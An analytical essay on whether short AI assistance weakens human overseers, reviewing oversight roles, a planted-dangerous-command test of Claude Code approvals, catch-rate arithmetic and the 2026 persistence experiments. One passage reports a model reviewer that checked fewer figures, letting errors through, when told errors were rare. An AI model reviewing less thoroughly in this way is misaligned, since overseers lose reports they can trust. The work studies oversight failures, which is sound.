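# Short AI assistance and the erosion of human persistence in oversight work

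## What human overseers do, and four ways AI help can weaken them

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system's operation and output. These people intervene where needed by correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case to someone senior. Human oversight is one of the most common safeguards proposed for AI in high-stakes settings, and some laws require it.

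Overseers increasingly use AI help themselves. A fact-checker starts from search results that a model has gathered, and a programmer asks one model to explain code that another wrote. This help can make people faster and more accurate while they have it. But in experiments published in 2026, people who had a short session of AI help did worse once it ended, and in some tests they gave up sooner. Judging how much this matters for oversight requires knowing what overseers do and distinguishing several effects that are often grouped under loose terms such as "over-dependence".

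### The work and its vocabulary

Some overseers rate model outputs. Developers refine chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers as the reward. Raters typically judge small items. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave each rater single sentences from a chatbot's answers. The rater looked for evidence online and marked each sentence as, for instance, accurate, unsupported or disputed, completing about 25 an hour. If raters reward answers that merely look good, training will produce more of them.

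Others approve or review the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps, such as editing files and running commands, with little direction. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally required the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Reviewing finished code is slower, and it is harder in that the code may contain a silent defect, an error that the visible tests do not reveal. A reviewer who only confirms that the tests pass will miss it.

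In medicine and similar fields, people check automated decisions. Gaube and colleagues use the example of software that scans head CT images for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist looks at the highlighted regions and the images themselves, then decides what to do, often in a hurry.

In all of this work some items are hard cases, whose correct judgement needs more time or thought than the typical item.

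Such arrangements are usually called "human in the loop". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for people who review and approve actions before a system executes them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces a wider history, in which aviation contributed the idea of a person who prevents harm, autonomous weapons the idea of one who authorises a grave action, and machine learning the idea of one whose responses train the model. In the wide sense, a human is in the loop wherever a person, including a rater, must review, approve or correct what an AI system does.

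Scalable oversight is a response to the limits of human overseers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues framed the problem in 2016 as making good use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The term now covers methods that use AI to help people supervise AI whose work they could not judge well alone. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean just handling a large number of items.

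One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Another is recursive reward modelling, in which models supervise other models in a hierarchy with human judgement at the top. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the evidence for debate as mostly theoretical. According to *Comprehension Audits*, no leading AI company has been documented using such protocols in production.

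Rater assistance is more modest and easier to test. The person still gives the verdict, but an AI supplies searches, evidence, critiques or a suggested answer. It works well with confidence-based routing (Jain and colleagues call it hybridization), which uses the AI's verdict on items where its confidence is high and sends the rest to people.

### Bainbridge's irony

The concern that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks is much older than chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and cockpits, where automatic control ran the process and a human operator stood by for trouble. She pointed out that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks are hard because the operator usually takes over when something has already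 gone wrong, and so needs more skill than average. Yet automation has removed the daily practice that maintained this skill. Control movements become less refined with disuse, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it. Monitoring is also hard, because even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

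Confidence-based routing also leaves people with the harder cases. At the threshold that Jain and colleagues chose, people received 280 of 1,918 sentences. The majority vote of unaided raters was right on 80.6% of the whole set but only 71.3% of those 280, so the sentences that the AI was unsure about were harder for people too. It is less clear whether the loss of practice also occurs with AI. Mitchell and colleagues think it does, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". However, theirs is a position paper, and it combines evidence on tired attention, misplaced trust and faded skill, which are different problems.

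### Four effects, by when they occur

**Checking less while help is present.** Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it has been reliable. Researchers can measure it by planting known errors in the work to see whether reviewers catch them, or by logging what reviewers open and for how long.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which would be fine if nearly all of the commands were safe. To test whether users catch dangerous ones, a research vendor swapped one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This looks like fading attention, though boredom or fatigue would produce the same decline as trust. Each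 tester also saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached fifty prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check.

**Following wrong advice while help is present.** Automation bias means following an automated suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Unlike a complacent reviewer, who doesn't look, a reviewer with automation bias may look, see the problem and still follow the suggestion.

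To measure over-reliance and under-reliance, researchers need advice they know is right on some items and wrong on others. They also need a comparison group without advice, because people get some items wrong anyway. Over-reliance means doing worse with help than without it on items where the help is wrong. Under-reliance means answering wrongly even though the help is right. Average accuracy can hide both. An assistant that is right nine times in ten may raise the average while making people worse on the one item in ten it gets wrong, where a human was needed. Jain and colleagues found over-reliance when they showed raters the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict.

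**People can give up sooner just after AI help ends.** Persistence is the willingness to keep working on a hard item instead of skipping it or settling for a quick answer. Researchers test it by taking the help away, then giving the same items to people who had it and people who never did. The main measure in the 2026 experiments is the skip rate, the share of items a person chooses to leave unanswered.

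Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave participants fraction problems with a "skip" button. They told them that wrong answers carried no penalty and that pay did not depend on the score, so nobody had to skip to avoid a loss. The skip rate captures only half of the definition of persistence, though, because someone who types in a hasty guess has also stopped persisting. Such guessing shows up, if at all, in unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task when no AI help is available.

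**Losing skill over months.** Deskilling is a decline in unaided skill after a period of working with automation. The natural way to measure it is to test people unaided before and after that period, ideally alongside colleagues who kept working by hand.

The best-known case is an observational study of colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, caution that the study cannot by itself separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections, including that the study did not report withdrawal times, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the scope out. Without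 them, nobody can say whether the doctors had become worse at seeing growths or had spent less time looking.

Evidence for one effect is therefore not evidence for another. A tester who approves a dangerous command at the fiftieth prompt might easily catch it the next morning, but a study that never removes the help cannot show this. Someone who skips a fraction problem minutes after losing a chatbot has hardly had time to forget how fractions work, but a test that stops after a few problems cannot show whether the reluctance lasts until the next day. The colonoscopy figures cover months, but doctors who tried less hard on each unaided procedure would produce the same fall as doctors who had lost the skill.

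### The catch rate

For most oversight work, what matters in the end is the catch rate, the share of real errors in the reviewed work that the reviewer finds. It is the product of two things:

catch rate = share of items examined closely × chance of finding the error when examined

Suppose a reviewer has 100 items, 10 of which contain an error. If she examines all 100 closely and has an 80% chance of spotting each error, she finds 8 on average. If she has grown used to a reliable system, she might examine only 50 and approve the rest unchecked. About 5 of the errors are in the half she examines, and she finds 80% of those, or 4. If she instead examines all 100 but is out of practice and spots each error only 40% of the time, she again finds 4 on average, which is the same 40% catch rate.

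These problems need different remedies. If she examines only half the queue, retraining will barely help. Even if she caught every error in that half, she would find 5 and miss the 5 in the rest. She needs a shorter queue, more time, or some reason to look. If she examines every item but is out of practice, urging her to examine more won't help. She needs practice, better evidence or a colleague who knows the subject.

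Complacency and lost persistence mainly lower the share of items examined closely. Deskilling and automation bias lower the chance of finding an error. Automation bias belongs in the second group because the reviewer has the item in front of her and accepts the AI's wrong verdict. The division is not exact, because "closely" needs a cut-off, such as opening the source document, and a reviewer who gives up halfway through an item can fall on either side of it.

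In an experiment on AI reviewers, which is not evidence about people, examining a smaller share of the work was enough to let errors through. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had a model check short financial briefs containing nine figures each. When he told the model that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief. The share of briefs in which wrong figures got through rose from zero to 22.5%, entirely because the model checked less.

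A shortage of time can affect either part of the formula. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the condition for adequate review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L the time one proper review takes and C the reviewer time available. If the invented reviewer needs six minutes per item and has 300 minutes instead of 600, she can review half the items properly or give each one three minutes. Lijo's model of checking, which he takes from search theory, puts the chance of finding an error within V minutes at 1 − e^(−V/κ), where V is now the time spent on one item and κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. By this model, if six minutes gives an 80% chance, three minutes gives about 55%, so she would find between 5 and 6 errors by going quickly through everything and 4 by reviewing half the queue properly. But the model assumes that steady looking can turn up an error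 from the first minute. With three minutes per item, she would miss the error in a hard case that takes five minutes of reading before anything seems wrong.

Organisations can't easily see any of this in their own records, because they log only the errors that someone catches. When the reviewer's catch rate halves, she logs 4 errors instead of 8, and the AI appears to have improved. An organisation can detect the drop by planting errors, but that doesn't explain why the reviewer missed them. Anthropic's vendor, for example, recorded whether each tester approved the dangerous command, and that record can't distinguish a tester who never read the command from one who read it and saw nothing wrong.

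The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly between the items a reviewer examines and the ones she skips. Suppose that 20 of the 100 items are hard cases and contain 6 of the 10 errors. If she skips those 20, she still examines 80% of the queue, and at her usual 80% chance of spotting an error, the formula predicts 6.4 catches. But the items she examines contain only 4 errors, so she will catch 3.2 on average. The formula should therefore use the share of error-containing items that she examines. When the skipped items are the hard ones, a small rise in the skip rate can greatly reduce the catch rate.

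## The experiments on persistence after a short period of AI help

The evidence that people give up sooner after AI help comes mainly from three randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues, who posted their paper in April 2026 and revised it in October. They recruited 1,222 people in the US through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. According to Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, the work has since passed peer review, and the team presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling in San Francisco. The experiments provide reasonable evidence that a short session of AI help lowers unaided accuracy right afterwards. The evidence for lost persistence is weaker, and the closest later experiments by other teams did not measure skipping.

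### The set-up

In Experiment 1, the researchers randomly assigned 354 people to an AI group (191 people) or a control group (163 people). Both groups worked through 15 fraction problems, which grew from one-step sums such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step expressions such as ((2/3 + 1/4) × 6/7) ÷ 3/5. The AI group had a chat sidebar running GPT-5 for the first 12 problems, but not for the last three. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant who typed "answer?" got a correct answer at once. The control group did all 15 problems without help. Participants in both groups saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could press "skip".

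Liu and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that they removed the AI "without warning". Their instructions had told the AI group that ChatGPT would not be available for some of the problems, so participants knew they would lose the help but not when.

Experiment 2, with 667 people, fixed two flaws in the first experiment. Before anyone used the AI, everyone tried three one-step problems unaided, so the researchers could exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions. The control group also got a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to those three problems and disappeared when the AI group lost its chatbot, so a sudden change of screen could no longer explain a difference between the groups. After the pretest, participants got 11 problems with the sidebars and three without.

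Experiment 3 tested 201 people on reading instead of fractions, using questions like those in the SAT, the US college admission test. Participants read two short texts that disagreed, for instance about whether esports are sports, and chose from four options how one text's author would respond to the other. They answered one pretest question, then five questions with a sidebar, which held reading tips for the control group, and three without it.

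The results come from the three unaided items at the end. For each person, Liu and colleagues computed the share of these items answered correctly (the solve rate) and the share skipped (the skip rate). A skipped item lowers the solve rate just as a wrong answer does.

### What happened when the help ended

In both fraction experiments, the AI group solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group while the chatbot was available, but solved fewer and skipped more on the unaided items.

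| | Experiment 1: fractions | Experiment 2: fractions with pretest | Experiment 3: reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed (AI / control) | 185 / 122 | 308 / 277 | 85 / 83 |
| Unaided solve rate (AI / control) | 0.57 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| Effect on solve rate, d (95% interval) | −0.42 (−0.66 to −0.19) | −0.19 (−0.36 to −0.03) | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) |
| Unaided skip rate (AI / control) | 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.01 |
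| Effect on skip rate, d (95% interval) | 0.25 (0.02 to 0.48) | 0.10 (−0.07 to 0.26) | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.72) |

The d in the table is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. In Experiment 1, the AI group's solve rate was 16 percentage points lower than the control group's and the standard deviation was about 38 points, so d was 16/38, or 0.42. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the control group would outscore a random member of the AI group about 62% of the time at a d of 0.42 and about 55% of the time at 0.19. With no difference between the groups, it would be 50%.

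The 95% interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For solve rates, all three intervals lie below zero, though only just in Experiment 2. For skip rates, the interval in Experiment 2 includes zero, so that result is consistent with either a modest rise in skipping or no rise.

People in Experiment 1 skipped items unevenly. The AI group's skip rates had a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.36. Because each person had only three items, these two figures nearly determine the distribution. About seven in ten people skipped nothing, and about one in eight skipped all three items. By the same calculation, about one in twelve people in the control group skipped all three. The difference between the groups therefore came largely from a minority who stopped trying altogether.

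Participants in the reading experiment skipped very few items. A skip rate of 0.08 among 85 people is about 20 items out of 255. The control group skipped two or three out of 249.

### How much of the gap is skipping

A lower solve rate can come from trying fewer items or from getting more of them wrong:

solve rate = share attempted × success when attempted

The AI group's higher skip rate accounts for roughly 40% of the gap in solve rate between the AI and control groups in Experiment 1, and wrong answers account for the rest. The AI group attempted 80% of the items and got 71% of those right, so it solved 57% of all items. The control group attempted 89% and got 82% of those right, so it solved 73%. If the AI group had attempted 89% of the items at its own success rate, it would have solved 63%, closing about 6 of the 16 points. If the extra attempts had succeeded at the control group's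 rate, they would have closed about 7 points. The 40% estimate averages these two results. The same calculation attributes about 40% of the gap to skipping in Experiment 2 and 46% in Experiment 3.

These percentages are imprecise because they use group averages, which Liu and colleagues round to two decimals. The rounding matters when the gap is only 6 points. In Experiment 2, rounding alone would allow any value from about a quarter to two thirds.

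People probably skip the items they find hard, and would have scored below their own average on those had they tried, so the formula probably overstates how much of the gap comes from skipping. If they skipped only items they would have got wrong anyway, skipping would explain none of the gap. But the formula also counts a hasty guess as an attempt, which understates the effect of lost persistence by putting it under "success when attempted".

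It is hard to accept the claim by Liu and colleagues that skipping measures motivation "independent of ability". They argue that, with no penalty for wrong answers, a skip must be a choice not to engage. But someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions has less reason to engage. If the control group had become better at fractions by practising, it would also have skipped less, even if both groups were equally willing to work.

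### Problems with the design

Experiment 1 deserves the least weight of the three because its exclusions were uneven. Liu and colleagues dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed people in the control group who couldn't do fractions, but such people in the AI group could copy the chatbot's answers and stay in. The control group lost 41 of 163 people (25%), while the AI group lost only 6 of 191 (3%).

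The difference in exclusion rates could explain the whole result. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have lost another 42 people. If those 42 solved none of the unaided problems, the other 143 had an average solve rate of 0.74, and the gap disappears. If the 42 averaged 0.2, a gap of about 5 percentage points remains, close to the 6 points in Experiment 2. The gap in skipping also disappears if the 42 skipped half of their unaided problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this confound, and the pretest in Experiment 2 fixes it. In that experiment, they excluded similar shares of the AI group (11.7%) and the control group (12.9%).

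Without Experiment 1, the evidence on persistence is a small, non-significant difference among 585 people and a larger one among 168. An average of the two, weighted by precision, gives a d of about 0.17 for skipping, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.32. This still favours a real but small effect, and it depends heavily on those 20 or so skipped reading questions.

In all three experiments, the AI group was larger than the control group from the start (191 against 163, 349 against 318 and 104 against 97). Random assignment with equal odds would produce a total imbalance this large about 6% of the time, so it may well be due to chance. The imbalance would matter if these counts leave out people who quit halfway. Twelve fraction problems with no help are tedious, and if impatient people in the control group quit, the remaining participants would make that group look more persistent.

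Liu and colleagues ran two checks on attrition. In Experiment 2, they kept only people who had solved all three pretest problems. The AI group's solve rate was then 0.78, still significantly below the control group's 0.85, but their skip rates of 0.07 and 0.05 did not differ significantly. (They report group sizes of 143 and 140, but their exclusion counts imply 142 and 145.) In the reading experiment, they removed the two lowest-scoring people from the AI group to make the groups equal in size. The AI group's solve rate rose to 0.78 and its skip rate fell to 0.06, and both still differed significantly from the control group's. These checks address differences in skill better than differences in patience, since someone who solves three easy problems may still tend to quit when bored.

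In Experiment 2, the researchers told the control group "We highly encourage you to use paper and pen" and asked them to take their time, but told the AI group to use the chatbot however they liked. In the reading experiment, they again advised only the control group to take their time. A person who has had pen and paper out for 11 problems is well placed to do three more, and someone who has just read advice not to hurry may be slower to skip. Neither the pretest nor the matching sidebar removes this difference in instructions, which the researchers could easily have avoided.

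The first unaided problem in both fraction experiments, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared among the practice problems. Control participants had solved it themselves or seen the solution after getting it wrong, but many participants in the AI group may have copied the answer. In Experiment 2, an 18-point gap on this problem would be enough to produce the entire 6-point gap in the average.

The experiments compare people who had AI help with people who had just practised without it. If the control group does better, AI help may have made people worse, or practice may have made the control group better. The pretest doesn't settle which. The control group's solve rate rose by only 0.01 from pretest to final test, but two of the three final problems were harder than anything in the pretest, so the group could have improved without its score rising much. A third group that spent the ten minutes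 on something unrelated would help separate the two explanations. Practice is a less likely explanation in the reading experiment, because five questions can't teach an adult much about reading.

The switch from AI help to unaided work may itself have affected the result. The control group did arithmetic throughout, while the AI group went from writing requests to doing arithmetic and had three problems in which to adjust. The sidebar in Experiment 2 meant that the screen changed in the same way for both groups, but only the AI group changed activity. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Skinner's AI*, describes the result as a withdrawal effect and compares it to extinction, the phase of a conditioning experiment in which a behaviour is no longer rewarded. If that is right, people still gave up more after losing the help, but the effect might fade once they get used to working alone. Liu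 and colleagues say they don't know whether it lasts for hours or days.

Everyone within an experiment earned the same fixed amount ($2.60 for about 13 minutes in Experiment 1), so skipping items raised a participant's hourly pay. Both groups had this incentive, so it can't by itself create a gap between them. But it means that people need less reluctance to skip an item, and the gap might be smaller if skipping carried a penalty.

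In the reading experiment, the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. The rule is sensible, since guessing among four options takes little effort and is right a quarter of the time. But it means that only the reading skip rate includes hasty guesses, so it measures something somewhat different from the skip rate for fractions.

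### Later experiments by other teams

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, came closest to repeating the fraction experiments. In August 2026 they gave Prolific users in the UK ten fraction problems to practise on and then six new ones to solve unaided. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, and expected people who had practised with a chatbot to do worse.

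The difference was in the expected direction but small. The 137 people with an ordinary chatbot solved 62% of the final problems on average, and the 146 without one solved 65%. In the study's statistical model, the odds of a correct answer were a fifth lower in the AI group (an odds ratio of 0.80), but the interval ran from a large harm (0.42) to a clear benefit (1.51). Converted from the published averages, the effect is a d of about −0.09, with an interval of roughly −0.32 to 0.14, which includes the −0.19 of Experiment 2. A study of this size had only about an even chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result does not contradict Liu and colleagues. It does make effects as large as −0.42 look unlikely for this kind of task and chatbot.

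Maier and colleagues suspect that their chatbot explains the weaker result. It offered guidance by default and gave a full answer only when someone explicitly asked, which fewer than 40% of the AI group ever did. But any of three other changes could also have narrowed the gap. The researchers told participants beforehand that the final test would measure unaided performance, which gave people a reason to learn. They showed everyone the correct solution after every practice problem, so even people who copied an answer saw how to get it. And none of the test problems had appeared before.

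Their outcomes do not include skip rates, but they did ask people to rate the mental effort of the final test on a nine-point scale. The average was 7.8 in the AI group and 7.6 in the group without AI. These ratings show no sign that the AI group tried less hard, although people are poor judges of their own effort.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid 124 participants for results on logic puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. During the middle 20 minutes, two of the three groups could buy help. Each request revealed the correct place of one object and cost a fraction of a point. Afterwards everyone worked unaided and earned 18 cents per solved puzzle. Accuracy in this phase was similar in all three groups (p = 0.91), but people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who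 had received none.

People who give up early should be faster, so the slower times count against a loss of persistence, at least when a correct answer earns money. The slower group may have been less skilled and needed longer to reach the same accuracy, which would fit with having missed practice but trying just as hard. The study is weak evidence either way, because each group had only about 40 people and 33 of the 82 who could buy help never did.

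Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) also found no harm on average in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, which used the board game Othello. They compared 111 people who played an endgame with an assistant that knew the best next move with 100 people who played it alone. The assisted players finished with about 27 of the 64 discs, against 21.5 for the others. In two later endgames without help, the people who had used AI had 0.25 more discs on average, with an interval from −0.58 to 1.09. The lower end is a d of about −0.19, so the interval barely includes an effect as large as the one in Experiment 2 and excludes one of −0.42. However, Li and colleagues admitted only people who passed a test of prompt writing and required them to send the assistant at least five messages, so their participants may have been better than most at getting something useful out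 of an AI. The number of discs is also a poor measure of willingness to continue.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment that also found no harm after the assistant was removed, and a modest benefit for people with less education. But the follow-up questions were about the task people had just done with the AI, so they show what people learned from that task, not how well they would do a new one.

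### Asking for answers

At the end of Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the 308 people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. Of these, 61% said mainly to get answers, 27% said for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. The answer-seekers solved 65% of the unaided problems and skipped 13%. The hint-seekers solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the control group's 77% and 7%. These results suggest that asking for answers may be harmful and asking for hints may be safe, but they don't establish either.

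But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start. The 37 who ignored it solved 0.89 of the unaided problems, well above the control group, although neither group had used AI. Ignoring a chatbot can't make someone better at fractions than people who never had one, so unless this was luck, these 37 were more able or more willing to begin with. If such people tend to avoid the chatbot, the answer-seekers will include fewer of them and would have done somewhat worse than the control group even without AI. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but its three one-step problems are a weak measure of how someone handles harder ones.

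Random assignment allows a better estimate if we assume that the chatbot harmed only the people who used it for answers. They made up 61% of the AI group, so the 6-point gap between the full groups implies an average effect of about 10 points among them. Comparing them directly with the control group gives a gap of 12 points. On this assumption, most of the answer-seekers' deficit is a real effect of the help, though the uncertainty in the 6-point gap means that the effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. The assumption is itself in question, since hints might do some harm or some good.

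The same correlation appears in the other experiments. In Maier and colleagues' study, participants with a chatbot who asked for more full answers did worse on the test. Less confident people asked for more answers and also scored lower, which could have explained the link, but it remained after the researchers adjusted for confidence. Li and colleagues found that Othello players who more often asked for the next move later played worse alone (a correlation of −0.22), while those who explained their own thinking to the assistant played better (0.36). They describe these as associations only. To find out whether asking for answers causes people to give up, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to a chatbot that gives answers and others to one that gives only hints, then count how often each group skips.

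## Why people give up sooner after help

Liu and colleagues measured how often people gave up, but their experiments can't show why. They tested people immediately after the help, on the same kind of task, and paid them the same whatever they answered. At least five explanations fit the results, and they have different implications for someone who checks AI work every day. For example, irritation at losing a chatbot should soon pass, but a reviewer who has missed practice will still lack it the next morning.

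### A rule for carrying on

The explanations are easier to compare with a simple rule. A person keeps working on a problem while

p × V > E + A

Here p is the person's estimate of her chance of success, V is what success is worth to her, E is how much effort the work seems to need, and A is the value of doing something else, such as finishing the study early.

Most of the rule comes from *The expected value of control*, in which Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) propose a theory of how the brain decides how much mental effort to invest. For each way of directing effort, they multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and subtract an amount that grows with the intensity of the effort. As evidence that people count effort itself as a drawback, they cite experiments in which people delayed their goals or gave up rewards to avoid demanding tasks. They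 also propose that one brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, does the calculation, but the rule doesn't depend on that.

The last term comes from Kurzban and Myers, in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*. They argue that the mind can do only a few demanding things at once, and that the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else it could be doing. They reject the idea that mental work becomes unpleasant because it uses up a physical resource. If they are right, E and A overlap, and adding them counts the shared part twice. Separating them is still useful because an experimenter can make a problem more laborious without making the alternative any better.

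Liu and colleagues' results fit a cost-benefit account better than a resource-depletion account. The control group had just done about a dozen fraction problems by hand and should have been more tired than the group that had AI help, yet it skipped problems less often.

The skip rate alone can't identify why people give up sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving a problem is worth 10 to a participant, she thinks her chance is 80%, the effort feels like a loss of 5, and leaving early is worth 2. She tries, because her expected gain of 8 is more than the effort and the value of leaving combined, which is 7. She would skip if the effort came to feel like a loss of 6.5, or if she came to think her chance was only 65%.

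Suppose that a bonus raises the value of success to 20. She would try in both cases, since the left side is now 16 or 13. Paying for accuracy should therefore narrow the gap in skipping under most explanations, although even a generous bonus is worth little to someone who believes she has almost no chance of success. Because most explanations predict the same narrowing, a bonus is a good way to test whether the effect matters in paid work but not why it happens.

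### A shifted sense of how long work should take

Liu and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that answers in seconds changes people's idea of how long a problem should take. A two-minute calculation then feels slow, which raises E. They compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to better circumstances and judge everything else from the new level. They also think the effect reinforces itself, because each task a person hands over makes the next unaided one feel harder. A shifted sense of time could also lower p, because someone who expects an answer within 20 seconds and has none after a minute may decide she is stuck.

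There is decent evidence that AI makes work feel easier while people have it. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) measured this with the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, and found that AI reduced the load on 15 of the study's tasks. But some participants had done most of the work before they asked for help. One had already summarised a satirical article about airline rules and only wanted the AI to expand the summary. There is little reason to expect the sense of time to shift for people like this. However, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks, so they may remember the help as faster than it was.

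Evidence from after the help ended gives this explanation less support. The effort ratings that Maier and colleagues collected after their final test hardly differed between people who had and hadn't used a chatbot. In the logic-puzzle study by Wu, Belem and colleagues, people who had received cheap help later spent longer on each puzzle, although they were paid for correct answers.

A cleaner test would use a slow chatbot that gives the same correct answers but takes about as long as solving the problem by hand. If its users later skipped problems as often as users of a fast chatbot, speed could not be the cause.

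### Poorer knowledge of one's own ability

Liu and colleagues also propose that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do, so they misjudge p and give up on problems they could have solved. It is plausible that p matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who were confident in their own abilities kept scrutinising AI output, while those with more confidence in the AI thought less critically. That is a correlation, though, and confident people may simply be better at the work.

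Most of the evidence suggests that AI makes people overestimate themselves, but it would have to make them underestimate themselves for them to give up sooner. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research in which people who relied on external systems thought they knew more than they did and took credit for information the system had supplied.

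Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found something similar with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, people with an optional chatbot were 77% confident in their answers, compared with 65% for people without one, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In their third, everyone had a chatbot for all but one puzzle, on which they were 77.5% confident but right only about 53% of the time. These puzzles are designed to make people overconfident, so results might differ for fractions. But people who overestimate their chances should try more problems.

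The explanation could still hold if overconfident people get discouraged quickly once a problem turns out to be hard. Researchers could check by asking people, before each unaided problem, how likely they are to solve it. If the AI group's estimates were at least as high as the control group's and it still skipped more problems, low estimates before starting could not explain the difference.

### Missed practice

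The control group practised while the AI group copied answers. Practice makes success more likely and problems easier, so the AI group was left with a lower p and a higher E. On this explanation, people skip more because the problems are harder for them, and their willingness to work is unchanged.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a 2026 analysis, found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. This gives some support to the general mechanism. The paper contrasts generative AI with calculators, which take over the arithmetic but leave the reasoning to the student.

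Still, less effort during practice doesn't always mean less learning. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. They put in less effort, but their later unaided letters were better than those of people who had searched the web or received personal feedback from human editors. A bare answer to a fraction problem teaches much less than a good example, which can show someone what to aim for.

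The last unaided problem in both fraction experiments, 3/4 ÷ 1/2, is a small test of why people skip problems. It takes one step, while the two before it take more. If people skip because they lack practice, the gap in skip rates between the groups should narrow on this easier problem. If the gap stayed just as wide, that would suggest people had stopped deciding whether to try each problem and had given up on the whole task.

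### Irritation and contrast

Losing a useful tool is annoying, and annoyance could make any work feel more laborious. Contrast is a separate possible cause, since even a person who doesn't mind losing the chatbot may find solo work dull after an easier session with it. Boredom would lower V, if the main reward is the satisfaction of solving the problem, and raise A, because a bored person would rather be elsewhere.

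The most direct evidence on contrast comes from four experiments that Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the logic puzzles, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. More than 3,500 people did everyday professional tasks, including writing a Facebook post, drafting an email and reviewing a subordinate's performance (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). Some used ChatGPT on the first task and then did a second one alone, while others did both alone.

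*Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, an article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports how people felt after moving from AI to solo work. They rated their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the work for its own sake, 11% lower on average, and their boredom 20% higher. The ratings of people who had worked alone throughout stayed fairly steady.

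Missed practice is an unlikely cause because the second task was different from the first. Someone who lets ChatGPT write a Facebook post hasn't missed much practice at brainstorming. The results also fit contrast better than irritation. People felt less in control while they worked with the AI, and their sense of control recovered when they worked alone, which would be unexpected if they resented the change. The main weakness is that these results are ratings of feelings. A bored person may still finish the job, and we can't tell from an 11% drop in motivation how many more problems she would skip.

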